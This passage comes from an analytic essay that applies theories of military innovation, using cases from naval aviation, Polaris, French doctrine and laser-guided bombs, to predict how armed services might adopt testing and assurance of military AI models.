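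In 1918 Britain, by contrast, moved its naval airmen into the new Royal Air Force, where, as van Tol puts it, advancement depended on belief in the strategic bomber. The officers who might have become the British Moffett or Reeves had left the Royal Navy, which did not regain control of carrier aviation until after Inskip recommended the change in 1937. Britain also had old carriers that it could not afford to replace, and the RAF opposed enlarging their air groups. The comparison therefore supports Rosen's model but does not separate the effect of careers from these other causes.

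Civilians also did more in the American case than Rosen's theory would suggest. Congress created the bureau and wrote the rule on commands, and a president overrode the list. Rosen treats such interventions as help for a change already under way. That is fair with regard to ideas, since nobody in Congress worked out how to fight with carriers. But a law that decides who may command a ship is part of the promotion system, and the Senate also confirms senior promotions, a power it used in Rickover's case. American civilians can therefore influence careers more than Rosen allows, if they are willing to work on details such as eligibility rules.

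### Marines and helicopters

The US Marine Corps needed a new purpose between the wars. Most officers took the Allied failure at Gallipoli in 1915 as proof that troops could not land against modern defences, but a war with Japan would require island bases, and in 1921 Major Earl Ellis wrote a plan for seizing them. Major General John Russell, the Corps's second-ranking officer and then its commandant, made seizing bases the Corps's main job. In 1933 the Corps set up the Fleet Marine Force for this job and suspended classes at its schools in Quantico so that staff and students could write a landing manual. Under Russell the Corps also began to promote officers by selection instead of seniority, so those who were good at the new work could rise faster. Civilians played little part except to pass the law on promotion, and this case probably fits Rosen's theory best.

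The Army's adoption of helicopters is a more disputed case. In the 1950s Generals James Gavin and Hamilton Howze argued that massed troops would die in a nuclear attack, and that helicopters would let troops disperse and still concentrate to attack. They tried the idea in map exercises and war games. The Army also taught some of its rising senior officers to fly, which gave aviation senior sponsors, much as the observers' course had in the Navy.

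Progress was modest until April 1962, when Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the Army that its aviation plans were too timid and ordered a new study. Howze led it and proposed whole divisions that moved by helicopter. The Army tested one and sent it to Vietnam in 1965. Rosen says that McNamara accelerated a change that Army officers had started. One objection is that this understates McNamara's role. Without him, the Army might have spent the 1960s buying a few more helicopters to carry supplies, and a change that comes ten years later may be too late for the war in which it was needed. But Army aviators in the Pentagon had helped to draft McNamara's orders, and he would have had little to order without them. Each theory therefore explains only part of the case.

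### Learning in wartime and buying under uncertainty

Rosen thinks that wars are a bad time to innovate, because a service first has to discover that it is measuring the wrong thing. British generals in the First World War could not see the value of tanks while they judged attacks by how far the front line moved. They saw it when they began to count the men lost in each attack. American submariners in the Pacific fairly quickly learned to hunt merchant ships, mostly because the Navy replaced cautious captains with younger ones, but the Navy took much longer to understand how the sinkings were affecting Japan's economy.

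A service at war with AI could make the same mistake. If headquarters counts only targets struck per hour, a test that delays a new model by a week will look like pure loss. If it also counts missiles wasted on decoys and shots at its own troops, the same test may look worthwhile. Assurance in wartime would thus depend on whether anyone records those errors, which is difficult because units under fire have more urgent work.

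Rosen treats new technology as a separate problem, because nobody knows in advance which design will work or what the enemy is building. He recommends that a service spend money on prototypes of several designs, in large part to gain information, and put off large orders until it knows more. He holds up the American missile programme after 1945 as a model, because it kept several lines of research open and eventually produced the Atlas and Polaris missiles.

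Testing several vendors' AI models before depending on any of them follows the same logic, and this may be the easiest part of assurance to justify in Rosen's terms. Early fielding can be a reasonable bet with software, though, because a unit can go back to last month's model, whereas an order for a thousand missiles is hard to reverse. It is a poor bet unless someone has kept the earlier model and a record of the tests it passed.

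### An officer who starts in 2026

Suppose that a service created a testing speciality for AI in 2026 and met every condition in Rosen's model. American officers normally become majors after 10 years of service, lieutenant colonels after 16 and colonels after 22, each give or take a year. (The Navy's equivalents are lieutenant commander, commander and captain.) Promotion to one-star general or admiral, the lowest flag rank, has no fixed point but typically comes after 24 to 28 years, so the table uses 26.

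| Officer on entering the speciality in 2026 | Colonel | One star |
|---|---|---|
| Newly commissioned | 2048 | 2052 |
| Major with 10 years' service | 2038 | 2042 |
| Lieutenant colonel with 16 years | 2032 | 2036 |
| Colonel with 22 years | already | 2030 |

The new lieutenant would become a one-star general in about 2052, or between 2050 and 2054 if the usual range holds. Sherman took a similar time, 27 years, to go from earning his wings to leading the Navy, though he rose higher and a world war helped him. She would not have long to use her rank. RAND, a defence research organisation, told Congress that officers who go no further than colonel must normally leave after 30 years, generally in their early fifties.

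The quickest remedy, shown in the lower rows of the table, is to bring in people who already have rank. The Navy did this with Reeves and King, and a service could do it now with a lieutenant colonel who has commanded in combat and is willing to spend two years learning to test models. It could also appoint outsiders directly, as the Army did in 2025 when it commissioned several technology executives as reserve lieutenant colonels in a unit called Detachment 201. But part-time officers who have never commanded troops are unlikely to sway a promotion board. Promoting officers early saves a year or two at each step.

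Congress has tried to loosen the system. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 2018, the chairman complained that the system could not quickly supply officers who had skills nobody had foreseen needing. A law passed that year let the services commission specialists at ranks up to colonel, move the best officers to the top of the promotion list and keep some officers for longer. These powers are optional, so a service that does not value a speciality can leave them unused.

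The defence department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for fielding the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The lieutenant's 26 years before her first star would contain more than 300 such periods. The target covers only the delay after a release, not how often models appear, but if one came out every two months, she would see about 150 in that time. According to Small Wars Journal, adaptation in current wars may also take as little as 30 days.

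Skills can outlast the equipment they were learned on, so the mismatch is less hopeless than the arithmetic makes it look. The biplanes on the *Langley* were scrapped long before their pilots commanded carriers, but what the pilots had learned about running a flight deck was still useful. A tester may also learn faster than a pilot did, because she could judge a dozen models in a two-year posting, while an officer testing fighter aircraft might see one new type. By 2030 she could have excellent expertise, but she would still be a captain when she had to tell a general that his new model had failed.

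If assurance has to keep pace with 30-day fielding, it can't wait for its specialists to become generals. So the power to stop a model has to belong to a post that a captain, a major or a civilian can hold, and a senior officer who already has standing has to back whoever uses it. Whether capable people still wanted the post in ten years would depend on the career prospects it offered.

### Could assurance win a war?

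Rosen's sequence also requires a theory of victory, and it is possible to write a decent one for assurance. In the next war both sides will have similar AI, much of it from the same few companies or copied from them. Commanders who trust their systems will let those systems act quickly, while officers on the other side will check every recommendation by hand and lose the speed AI was meant to give them. The trusted systems will also kill fewer friendly troops. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby, but ten days later a Patriot still killed a US Navy pilot. Air defences lose part of their value when an army has to hold them back to protect friendly pilots, and better testing beforehand might have preserved that value.

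An ambitious officer could build a career on this argument, but it overlooks that commanders can come to trust a system without testing. An impressive demonstration or a confident vendor can win their trust more easily, and misplaced trust lets them act just as quickly until something goes wrong. Wartime experience would eventually separate careful forces from merely confident ones, but the theory is hardest to prove in peacetime, when it would be most useful.

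The more serious objection is that testers seldom command. Carrier aviation gave young officers squadrons and ships to lead in battle, whereas a testing speciality offers laboratories, ranges and reports, and combat officers tend to regard its people as support. By law, Navy doctors, supply officers and others in the staff corps "may command only such activities as are appropriate" to their corps. Jelonek (1999), in *Toward an Air and Space Force*, compared the Air Force's space officers with the Navy's early flyers and found that pilots similarly doubted that the space specialists understood operations, which slowed the integration of the two. Congress created a separate service for space in 2019.

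The engineers in Moffett's bureau thought they should have the main say in designing and buying aircraft. The planners, mostly combat aviators, disagreed. Moffett, whom Rosen credits with building naval aviation, generally backed the planners. This is an awkward precedent for AI assurance, which at the highest level of adoption requires operators such as these aviators to accept a technical specialist's refusal.

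The rule that technical people do not command has exceptions. Test pilots lead squadrons and some become generals, and Rickover's engineers commanded submarines. In each case the service treats them as pilots or submariners first. This suggests that a separate corps of AI testers would be a mistake, at least as the only route. A service would do better to make testing a posting that future combat commanders want. Following the example of the 1926 law, it could require anyone who is to command a unit with AI targeting to have qualified in testing it. Senior officers would probably get a short course with a generous pass mark, as the observers did, but Reeves took only the observers' course and still changed the fleet.

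Even so, assurance looks more like a supporting task than a theory of victory, and most of it is what Rosen calls reform. It will probably spread the way the barricade on the *Langley* did, because officers with a larger idea need it. Those officers would support automated tests that let a unit accept a new model in days, but not a rule that keeps the model off the network for six months.

### What the records would show

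If Rosen's model explains why a service adopts AI assurance, the earliest sign should be a respected combat officer arguing in print, before any civilian order on the subject, that untested AI will lose battles. Exercises should then include models that fail, umpires should mark commanders on how they cope, and officers' annual reports should start to mention this.

Promotion boards provide the next evidence. Each board receives written guidance from the civilian head of its service on what experience to value, and officers read it closely. A line about testing AI would be encouraging, but it would be weak evidence until the promotion results come out. Those results are hard to interpret when few testers are considered. If a service normally promotes 70 per cent of the majors it considers, and 10 testers come up, 5 or fewer will succeed about one year in seven by chance alone. It therefore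 takes several years of results to show that a speciality is a dead end. A service can also be slow to promote officers it badly needs, as happened with drone pilots.

Command lists, which name the officers chosen to lead battalions, squadrons and ships, are better evidence. A researcher can count how many of those officers have done a tour in testing and check whether the number is rising. A rule reserving particular commands for qualified officers would be stronger evidence still, especially if the service had asked for it.

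The creation of a new branch is the sign that gets the most attention, but it is the least useful. The Army made aviation a separate branch in 1983, eighteen years after its helicopter division went to Vietnam, so the absence of a branch means little. A new branch can protect its members' promotions, but it can also isolate them from the rest of the service. The AI career fields that the services are now setting up fit Rosen's model only if officers from them go on to lead combat forces.

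It would count against Rosen's theory if a service came to refuse untested models routinely while its testers still retired as majors. New careers would then have been unnecessary, and outside pressure or officers' existing beliefs about safe practice would have to explain the change. It would also count against the theory if a popular chief of staff backed testing and the testers won promotion, but those who became colonels waived the tests as readily as other officers.

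## Service culture, rivalry between services and change from the field

Service culture means the beliefs and norms that make some ways of fighting seem natural to a service and others unthinkable. New officers quickly learn what their service admires, what embarrasses it and what nobody suggests. Scholars who begin from culture argue that it shapes how officers understand an order or a threat, well before they choose how to respond. For example, a colonel who trained as a tester and still waives tests may be doing what his service taught him as a new officer.

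In his 2006 review *The Future of Military Innovation Studies*, the defence analyst Adam Grissom sorted the field into four schools. Two follow Posen and Rosen, a third attributes change to rivalry between services, and the fourth to culture. According to Griffin, work that stresses culture has largely dominated the field since then.

### The French army and its one-year conscripts

Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) re-examines the French and British forces that Posen had studied. The French army of the 1930s fits poorly with Posen's expectation that services prefer the offensive and seek money. It adopted a defensive doctrine without an order from civilians. In 1936 the government thought the army's budget request too small and added five billion francs to the nine billion that General Gamelin, the chief of staff, had asked for.

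Kier shows that many French generals still meant to attack in the decade after the First World War, which counts against the usual explanation that the slaughter at Verdun led the army to adopt a defensive doctrine. Marshal Foch and others wanted frontier fortifications to serve as bases for an advance, and under the war plans of the 1920s, the army would strike into Germany and cut the country in two.

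Domestic politics changed. The French Left feared that long-serving professionals would obey a general who marched on Paris, while the Right wanted such troops to keep order. In 1928 the Left and its allies cut conscription to one year. The army's leaders objected, but they still had a choice about doctrine. They had enough money, they knew what the Germans were writing about armoured warfare, and no minister told them to stay on the defensive. They concluded that they had to because French officers believed that one-year conscripts could hold a prepared position but could not attack, even though the German army had attacked successfully with reservists in 1914.

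Charles de Gaulle, then a little-known officer, shared the belief. He proposed an armoured force of 100,000 professionals, each serving six years. The Left would never have voted for this. He could have made the plan easier to accept by giving the tanks to conscripts, but he insisted on professionals. The high command also rejected the plan, because it would have taken the best soldiers from the rest of the army.

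Kier has to show that the officers believed this and were not just making excuses. Her best evidence comes from before 1914, when the French army dismissed intelligence that Germany would put reservists in the front line. It therefore underestimated the German attack by at least 680,000 men, a mistake that could not have served the army's interests. She also has to show that the belief did not simply follow from France's situation. At Versailles in 1919, France and Britain both wanted a weak Germany, yet the French proposed that Germany keep a conscript army, while the British proposed a professional one.

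France's return to two-year service in 1935 exposes a weak point in Kier's argument. General Weygand, who had led the army, had said that the damage was done when service fell below two years. If officers had meant this, they should have been willing to consider attacking again, but the 1936 manual still prescribed slow battles under tight central control. Kier could reply that most of the wartime army would be reservists who had served only one year. Even so, the officers' belief outlasted the reason they gave for it, which makes it look more like habit. In *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, the historian Douglas Porch disputes the claim that doctrine caused the defeat, and blames the way France and Britain carried their doctrines out. If he is right, Kier may still have explained the doctrine, but it mattered less than she thought.

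### Checklists and initiative

Kier's sequence applies fairly directly to AI assurance. Civilians impose a limit, and a service's beliefs determine which responses its officers can imagine. The same order, such as a ministry's ban on any unit using a targeting model that has not passed a test, should therefore produce different practices in different services.

The order would look familiar to a service that prizes procedure and certification. Mechanics there already sign for each repair, crews read checklists aloud, and officers have to explain any step they skip. This service would probably put the test into its manuals within a couple of years and keep good records of which version had passed. It would have more trouble after certification. A crew that has learned to trust certified equipment may keep trusting it when snow falls and the model starts to miss trucks. Staff who spent a year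 obtaining the certificate will also be reluctant to start again when the vendor ships an update.

*Warfighting*, the US Marine Corps manual of 1989, teaches officers to understand their commander's purpose and act on it without waiting for instructions. Officers trained this way might take the ministry's order as a sign that headquarters did not trust them, and some would work around it. But they would also be quicker to switch off a model that behaved oddly, since the Corps rewards them for using their judgment. They would be less likely to record the fault, so the next unit would run into it too.

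A ministry that understood this could word its order differently for each service. It might tell the first that a certificate expires with every update, and the second that the lieutenant at the scene has authority to shut the system down.

An Australian Army article, *‘Fixed, Determined, Inviolable’ Military Organisational Culture and Adaptation*, describes military culture as a collection of sub-cultures. A Marine pilot follows his checklist as closely as an Air Force pilot does. Predictions based on service culture therefore work better for branches than for whole services. Aviators should accept certified AI sooner than infantry officers in the same service.

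The Australian article also defends military conservatism. Officers who wait until a technology has proved its worth protect their service from fads, which is sensible when a mistake can mean defeat. Their caution may create demand for assurance, but sceptical officers can also simply decline to use AI, which delays the technology without producing any assurance. Once AI seems ordinary, their successors may lack both their caution and any tests to rely on.

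### Leaders, models to copy and shocks

Kier's account explains why services stay the same better than it explains how they change. Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff took up that problem in their edited volume *The Sources of Military Change* (2002). According to Griffin's summary of their joint work, senior leaders can deliberately reshape a culture, an external shock can force a change, or a service can copy other professional militaries.

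The manual *Warfighting* came out of a deliberate effort to change the Marine Corps. General Alfred Gray, who became commandant in 1987 for a four-year term, issued it, reorganised the Corps's schools into a university and gave officers a reading list. Terriff, who studied the episode, stresses that Marines have long feared the Corps would be abolished, and that this made them readier to accept that they had to fight differently. By analogy, a service chief could make assurance part of how officers see themselves by tying it to something they already cared about, such as never leaving fellow troops exposed. The chief would have to work quickly, because a successor might have other interests.

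Copying another country's forces can be quicker. Farrell's example is the Irish army of the 1920s, whose founders organised a conventional army much like Britain's because they thought a proper army looked like that. They had just fought the British as guerrillas, and a small, poor country with one powerful neighbour might have been expected to build on that experience. Armies that admire the American or British forces may likewise copy the titles, forms and manuals of AI assurance, but it is unclear whether they would ever refuse a system. If the Americans then dropped the practice, the imitators would lose their reason for keeping it.

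Thomas Crosbie's *Book review/Compte rendu*, on a book about military innovation, describes how new theories of war spread by imitation through the Israel Defense Forces, as officers repeated fashionable language they did not understand, with disastrous results. AI assurance also has plenty of vocabulary that officers could repeat without understanding.

The US Army after Vietnam is the standard example of a shock prompting change. Failure there made officers willing to rethink how they fought, which led to AirLand Battle, the 1982 doctrine for stopping a Soviet invasion of Europe by striking deep behind the leading troops. Oddly, the Army responded to failure against guerrillas by preparing to fight tanks. The new doctrine came about nine years after the American withdrawal.

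A service could draw different lessons from an accident with AI. If a targeting model killed friendly troops, the inquiry might blame untested software and recommend testers. It might equally blame the crew and recommend more training, or persuade the service to abandon such models. The best guide to which lesson a service would choose is probably how it explained its last serious accident.

### Soviet theory, American weapons, Israeli practice

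In the 1970s and 1980s, sensors, computers and guided weapons made it possible to find a target far behind the front and hit it immediately. Dima Adamsky's *The Culture of Military Innovation* compares how the United States, the Soviet Union and Israel responded. The Americans built the weapons for about a decade without changing their ideas about war. Soviet officers worked out a theory of what the weapons meant before their own industry could make many of them. Israel was the first to use them in battle, in Lebanon in 1982, but developed a concept for their use only after the other two countries had.

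In *The Culture of Military Innovation*, Adamsky argues that experts in different societies learn to reason differently. He calls this their cognitive style and presents it as the link between a nation's culture and its ability to understand a military revolution. In his account, Americans treat security as an engineering problem, Soviet theorists start from the whole and work down to the parts, and Israelis focus on solving immediate problems.

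*The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*, a chapter of the book, shows that the Americans had access to Soviet thinking on the subject. The CIA translated a major Soviet work in 1974 and later described quite accurately how Soviet forces meant to link reconnaissance to long-range fire. Yet American intelligence predicted that the new technologies would bring only gradual improvements. In the late 1980s a government commission complained that the Soviets fully appreciated what these weapons implied and the Pentagon did not. Andrew Marshall, the head of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, did not circulate the argument that the weapons amounted to a revolution until the early 1990s.

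Factors other than culture can explain much of this. The weapons were aimed at Soviet tank columns, so Soviet officers had the strongest reason to study them, and developing theory cost less than making microchips. The historian Azar Gat also argues that the Americans were not as slow as Adamsky suggests, because AirLand Battle and its NATO counterpart had begun to incorporate the new technology in the 1970s. Adamsky replies that those ideas were immature and that most officers still saw guided weapons as a way to do the same job better.

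Farley (2010), in *Sunday Book Review*, points to a different problem, that the three cases aren't independent. Soviet writers were reacting to American weapons, and the Israelis read Soviet journals while using American technology. Because the countries borrowed from one another, their cases are closer to one test of a theory than to three.

If Adamsky is right, assurance should also develop in a different order in each country. Americans would build tools first, such as automated tests and dashboards, and take years to ask how a commander should plan around a model that might fail. They would therefore reach the third of the five levels of adoption (money and staff) well before the fourth (written doctrine and training). A force in the Soviet tradition would publish a theory of machine reliability before it had many machines. Israelis would fix faults between operations and write little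 down. The Defense Innovation Unit's request in March 2026 for a system that could test any vendor's model fits the American pattern, though a single request is weak evidence.

### How to test a cultural explanation

A fair criticism of cultural explanations is that they can fit any outcome after the fact. Aviators' fondness for checklists could explain why the Air Force adopted assurance, but pilots' dislike of interference could equally explain why it refused. Scholars have not always helped. In a 2015 post on the blog Defence-in-Depth, Griffin described how officers ask researchers how to become better at learning and are told that it depends, because each military's culture is unique.

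A cultural explanation can be tested only if someone describes the culture before the decision it is supposed to explain. Kier recommends reading academy courses, training manuals, internal letters and professional journals, and looking for what a service treats as taboo. For AI assurance, a researcher could read everything a service published in, say, the five years before an order on AI testing. The researcher could check whether the service usually blamed a person or a system in its accident reports, what happened to the careers of officers who stopped an exercise because something seemed unsafe, how often the service waived its existing safety rules, and whether anyone found the waivers embarrassing.

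The researcher would then predict which service will comply soonest and which part of the order each will neglect. Ideally, whoever reads the old documents should not know how the services later behaved. A random guess has only a 1 in 120 chance of ranking all five American services correctly, so a correct ranking would be some evidence that culture predicts compliance. It would be much weaker evidence if the richest service came first and the poorest last, because money could explain that ranking just as well. The best test would compare two services that have similar budgets and face the same order, but whose old documents suggest opposite habits. If they then behaved alike, culture would not have helped predict their behavior.

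Most of these scholars claim less for culture than the critics suppose. Griffin notes that Kier claims "causal autonomy" for culture but also defends the usefulness of other explanations, and that Adamsky takes care to make his account compatible with theories based on outside threats. In a 2011 book on adaptation in war, Williamson Murray argues that necessity and technology drive adaptation and that culture determines how well a force responds to them. Griffin regrets this modesty because it keeps the theories from competing, but it seems about right for assurance. A forecaster can probably use a service's culture to predict what sort of assurance it will practise and which parts it will skip, but whether it starts at all depends more on orders, money and accidents.

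### Rivalry and the Polaris missile

A country's armed services compete for money and missions, and this competition can make them change faster than any of them would like. According to *‘Fixed, Determined, Inviolable’*, Admiral Sir Jackie Fisher, who ran the Royal Navy before the First World War, claimed that every penny wasted on the army cost the navy two.

In the mid-1950s the US Air Force dominated the country's long-range nuclear forces and so received a large share of the defense budget. The US Navy set up a special office in late 1955 to put ballistic missiles to sea, and in November 1960 the submarine *George Washington* left on the first patrol with sixteen Polaris missiles. Five years was very quick for a new missile, a new kind of submarine and a new mission. In a 1996 thesis, Owen Cote compared this with Trident II, a more accurate missile that the Navy developed much more slowly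 when the Air Force was less of a threat to it. Rivalry does not explain all of the difference, because the shock of the Soviet Sputnik launch in 1957 also brought Polaris more money.

The Polaris office was famous for its management methods, especially a computerised scheduling technique called PERT. Harvey Sapolsky, whose 1972 history remains the main account of the programme, found that PERT did more to impress outsiders than to run the project. Visitors saw the charts, concluded that the Navy knew what it was doing and left it alone. A service competing for AI money could use assurance in the same way, showing outsiders impressive test scores that nobody consults before making a decision.

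Speed also made defects easier to miss. In the mid-1960s, weapons scientists found that a safety device in one version of the Polaris warhead had probably left a large share of those warheads unable to explode. Rivalry was only partly to blame, because a pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 had also limited what anyone could check. But the Navy had relied for several years on a weapon that might not have worked, and nothing in peacetime operations had revealed the fault.

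Competition can also reward a service for looking modern. Griffin traces this school to Andrew Bacevich's study of the US Army in the 1950s. The Army reorganised its divisions for nuclear battle, partly to compete with the Air Force, and abandoned the scheme within a few years.

Rivalry between services mostly discourages assurance, because the service that fields a system first usually gets the mission. Rivalry could help only if both services had to run their systems through the same independent test. Each would then have a reason to publicise the other's failures, even if its officers would never criticise their own targeting model. Services can also agree not to look closely at each other's work, which is easier when no common test exists.

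### What units change for themselves

Grissom's main criticism in 2006 was that all four schools focused on the top of the organisation. In their accounts, civilians, generals and service leaders made decisions and units carried them out. He pointed to cases where change had started with units in the field. In the Spanish Civil War, German gunners fired an 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun at tanks and found that it destroyed them. A German army review of anti-tank weapons in 1937 specifically rejected the gun for that role, but it later became one of the most feared anti-tank weapons of the Second World War.

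The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan produced many more studies of this kind, partly because armies were unusually willing to give researchers access. Farrell described how British battalions in Helmand improved from one tour to the next, and James Russell described similar improvement among American units in two Iraqi provinces. Anthony King questioned whether the British had adapted as successfully as Farrell thought. Nina Kollars studied gun trucks, cargo lorries that soldiers fitted with steel plate and machine guns to protect convoys. American soldiers invented them in Vietnam, but the Army let the practice lapse, and soldiers in Iraq had to work it out again. Israel went further than most in trying to preserve such knowledge. According to Raphael Marcus, its army set up formal ways to collect and pass on tactical lessons while fighting Hezbollah.

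These findings matter for assurance because units in combat already judge their equipment every day. If a program crashes or sends a patrol to the wrong street, soldiers stop using it and go back to paper maps. Even without a doctrine, this amounts to a demand for reliability that a vendor or a general can't easily ignore if usage falls to nothing. *Organising Military Innovation* (Stott, Pendlebury and Tracey, 2025) lists this kind of abandonment, or "de-adoption", among the subjects that researchers on organisations have neglected.

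The US Army's experience in Afghanistan shows that demand from the field can change what a service buys, but slowly. Soldiers there found the Army's official intelligence software slow and prone to crash, and from 2010 some units asked for a commercial program made by Palantir. In 2012 independent testing by DOT&E also found the official system unfit for operations. The Army still defended its programme, and Palantir lobbied and eventually sued. The company won the contract to replace part of the system in 2019, nine years after the first requests.

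Soldiers also see only some of a program's errors. They notice false alarms but often don't know when it has missed a vehicle. Suppose a hundred vehicles cross a valley and one program marks eighty of them. The analyst sees eighty correct boxes and trusts the program more. Another program marks ninety-eight of the vehicles but also mistakes a haystack for a vehicle ten times a day. She will probably keep the first program, although it misses ten times as many vehicles. To find the missed vehicles, someone has to go back and count what was really there, and a unit in combat rarely has the time.

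Improvisation can also undermine assurance. A sergeant who finds that last week's unapproved version works better will load it, and he may be right. But then nobody at headquarters knows which version the unit is running, and the test results on file no longer describe it. Probably the best a service could do is make it easy for soldiers to report that they have rejected the approved version. If they could flag a bad result with one button, and a tester looked at it the next day, the Army would at least avoid having to rediscover the same faults.

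Another problem is that Grissom's definition of innovation excludes administrative reforms unless they clearly change how units operate. By that standard, a new testing office is not an innovation until a unit in the field does something differently because of it. This seems a sound rule for judging progress on assurance.

### Money and disruption

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz proposed adoption-capacity theory to explain why some countries adopt a new way of war while others never do. In this theory, adoption depends on how much money an innovation requires, especially for equipment with no civilian use, and how much it disrupts the organisation that adopts it. Expensive innovations spread slowly and mostly to rich states. Organisations adopt disruptive ones more easily if they are young, experiment a good deal and define their purpose broadly enough to survive a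 change in method. Aircraft carriers are both very expensive and very disruptive to adopt, which is why so few navies operate them in any number.

Assurance looks cheap by comparison, so money alone should not stop any large service from testing its models. If an AI tester costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, a team of fifty costs $12.5 million a year, less than a sixth of the price of one F-35 fighter. Computing and test ranges would add to that, but the services don't have to pay for all of the tools themselves, because civilian companies also need to test AI.

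The disruption is harder to estimate. Automated tests that run overnight barely change anyone's job, but a rule that lets a major in a testing office block a system that a general favours changes who has power over what the service buys, when it can deploy and which programmes survive. Horowitz's theory therefore suggests that the tests will spread widely but the power to block systems will not. It also suggests that the US Space Force, founded in 2019, is more likely to adopt assurance practices than the Army or the Navy, because fewer of its officers have built careers on doing things the old way. This advantage may be small, since most of its first members came from the Air Force and brought their habits with them.

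Adamsky would also expect American services to acquire tools before they changed anything else, but for entirely different reasons. Two weak theories that agree support the prediction somewhat better than one does, but if the tools do arrive first, a forecaster will not know which theory explains why.

### The mechanisms compared

The speeds in the table come from the historical cases and are rough. Several mechanisms can operate at once, and usually do.

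| Mechanism | Who acts | What triggers it | How fast it works | What it predicts for assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian intervention (Posen) | Politicians, with a maverick or civilian experts | Fear of a rival or of failure | Orders within months; about six years for British air defence | Instructions and some money, but little more unless politicians fear AI failure more than delay |
| Promotion pathway (Rosen) | Senior officers with influence over promotions | A new theory of victory | Twenty years or more; less if mid-career officers join | Lasting support for tests that help a new way of fighting, less for refusals |
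| Existing service culture (Kier) | Officers interpreting an order | A limit imposed from outside | Shapes the response at once; itself changes over decades | Certificates where officers prize procedure, quick shutdowns where they prize initiative |
| Planned cultural change (Farrell and Terriff) | A service chief | Belief that the service must change to keep its role | About four years to begin, longer to last | Real adoption if the chief ties it to existing loyalties and his successor agrees |
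| Emulation (Farrell and Terriff) | Officers who admire another force | A wish to be a proper modern military | A few years on paper | Manuals and job titles, with doubtful practice behind them |
| External shock (Farrell and Terriff) | Service leaders after a failure | Defeat or a serious accident | About nine years for the US Army after Vietnam | More testing if the inquiry blames the system; otherwise more training, or no AI |
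| Style of military thought (Adamsky) | Theorists and planners | A new technology | About a decade from American weapons to American theory | In the United States, test tools well before doctrine |
| Rivalry between services | Service chiefs and programme offices | A mission or budget that nobody has secured | Five years for Polaris | Faster fielding and less testing, unless rivals must take the same test |
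| Change from the field | Units in combat | A tool that fails, or a problem no manual covers | Days to months, but easily lost | Soldiers drop visibly unreliable tools, miss hidden errors and load unapproved versions |
| Adoption capacity (Horowitz) | Service leaders, within their means | A practice that others have shown to work | Quick if cheap and undisruptive | Automated tests spread; the power to refuse a system mostly does not |

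## Testing the models on precision weapons and drones

Guided bombs and drones both started as small, peripheral projects in the US Air Force and became central to how it fights. The people involved left good records of who wanted the change and who did not, so the two cases allow a fair test of the mechanisms. A relevant difference for assurance is that the Air Force tested its guided bombs before relying on them, but took the Predator drone to war first and found many of its faults there.

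### From Eglin to the Thanh Hoa bridge

In the mid-1960s, an American pilot attacking a bridge dived at it, lined it up in his gunsight and judged when to release his bombs. F-105 crews over the most heavily defended part of North Vietnam had a circular error probable of 500 feet, meaning that half their bombs landed within 500 feet of the target. *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts, 2007) traces how guided munitions replaced this method. Watts flew fighters in Vietnam and later worked on the official survey of the 1991 air war.

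Engineers were the first to push for laser-guided bombs. From 1961 a group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida worked on laser guidance, because they expected Soviet surface-to-air missiles to shoot down aircraft that had to attack the same target repeatedly. The Army's missile laboratory in Alabama built the first working parts, a laser that put a pulsing spot of light on the target and a detector that could find it. Its engineers shared their results with Colonel Joe Davis, who was almost alone at Eglin in believing the idea would work. In the spring of 1965 the Air Force began a programme to fit laser kits to ordinary bombs.

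Autonetics and Texas Instruments competed for the contract. Autonetics did better at first, and the best two of its four drops missed by 24 and 52 feet. Texas Instruments had a cheaper kit, so it could afford eight drops and improve the design between them. Four of the eight landed 10 to 27 feet from the target, and the company won the contract. In the first combat trial, from May to August 1968, more than half of the 76 bombs hit their targets directly.

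The most famous demonstration was at Thanh Hoa, where a steel bridge about 70 miles south of Hanoi carried most of the supplies for the war in the south. In the first raid, in April 1965, light guided missiles "bounced off", as one pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine. The next day 46 aircraft dropped some 300 bombs and did no better. By 1968 the Air Force and the Navy had flown about 870 sorties against the bridge and lost 11 aircraft. On 13 May 1972, 14 F-4s attacked it with 24 laser-guided bombs and 48 unguided ones and knocked one span off its abutment. No train crossed for the rest of the year, although the North Vietnamese soon got trucks over and the aircraft had to attack again.

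*The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts 2013) cites an Air Force count of nearly 10,500 laser-guided bombs dropped between February 1972 and February 1973, of which more than 5,100 were direct hits. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Getting Closer* describes laser-guided bombs as 100 times more effective than unguided ones.

### Why success in 1972 changed so little

Yet the Air Force went into the 1991 Gulf War expecting unguided bombs to do most of the damage. Its commanders had some good reasons. General John Vogt, who had run the 1972 campaign from Thailand and Vietnam, took over the American air forces in Europe and worried about the weather there, because lasers need clear air. He recalled that during the eleven days of heavy bombing around Hanoi in December 1972, his crews could use laser-guided bombs during only one eight-hour period, and he expected the weather in Europe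 to be worse. He had also had only six of the pods that let an aircraft keep its laser on a target while manoeuvring.

Perhaps the major reason, in Watts's view, was the F-16, which entered service in the late 1970s with a computer that showed the pilot where an unguided bomb would land. Its pilots did so well in competitions that many officers thought a smart aircraft dropping a cheap bomb was nearly as good as a guided bomb. But those pilots were releasing from low altitude. Watts assumes an aiming error of 0.005 radians and a 45-degree dive. A bomb released at 3,500 feet is about 4,950 feet from the target along the line of sight, and 4,950 × 0.005 gives a miss of 25 feet, close enough for a 2,000-pound bomb to damage many targets. Over Iraq, guns and small missiles forced pilots to release from as high as 18,000 feet, which increased the distance to about 25,500 feet and the miss to 127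 feet. The competition scores were correct, but crews would not meet the same conditions in a war.

Watts also points to pilots' pride. In the fighter squadrons of the 1960s and 1970s, the pilot who bombed most accurately by eye was the most respected, and laser guidance threatened to make his skill worthless. The Royal Australian Air Force's *Dragons Jaw* (2021) describes the campaign against the bridge as a shift from the individual effort of aircrew to teams of engineers, scientists and analysts, which a fighter pilot could easily see as a demotion.

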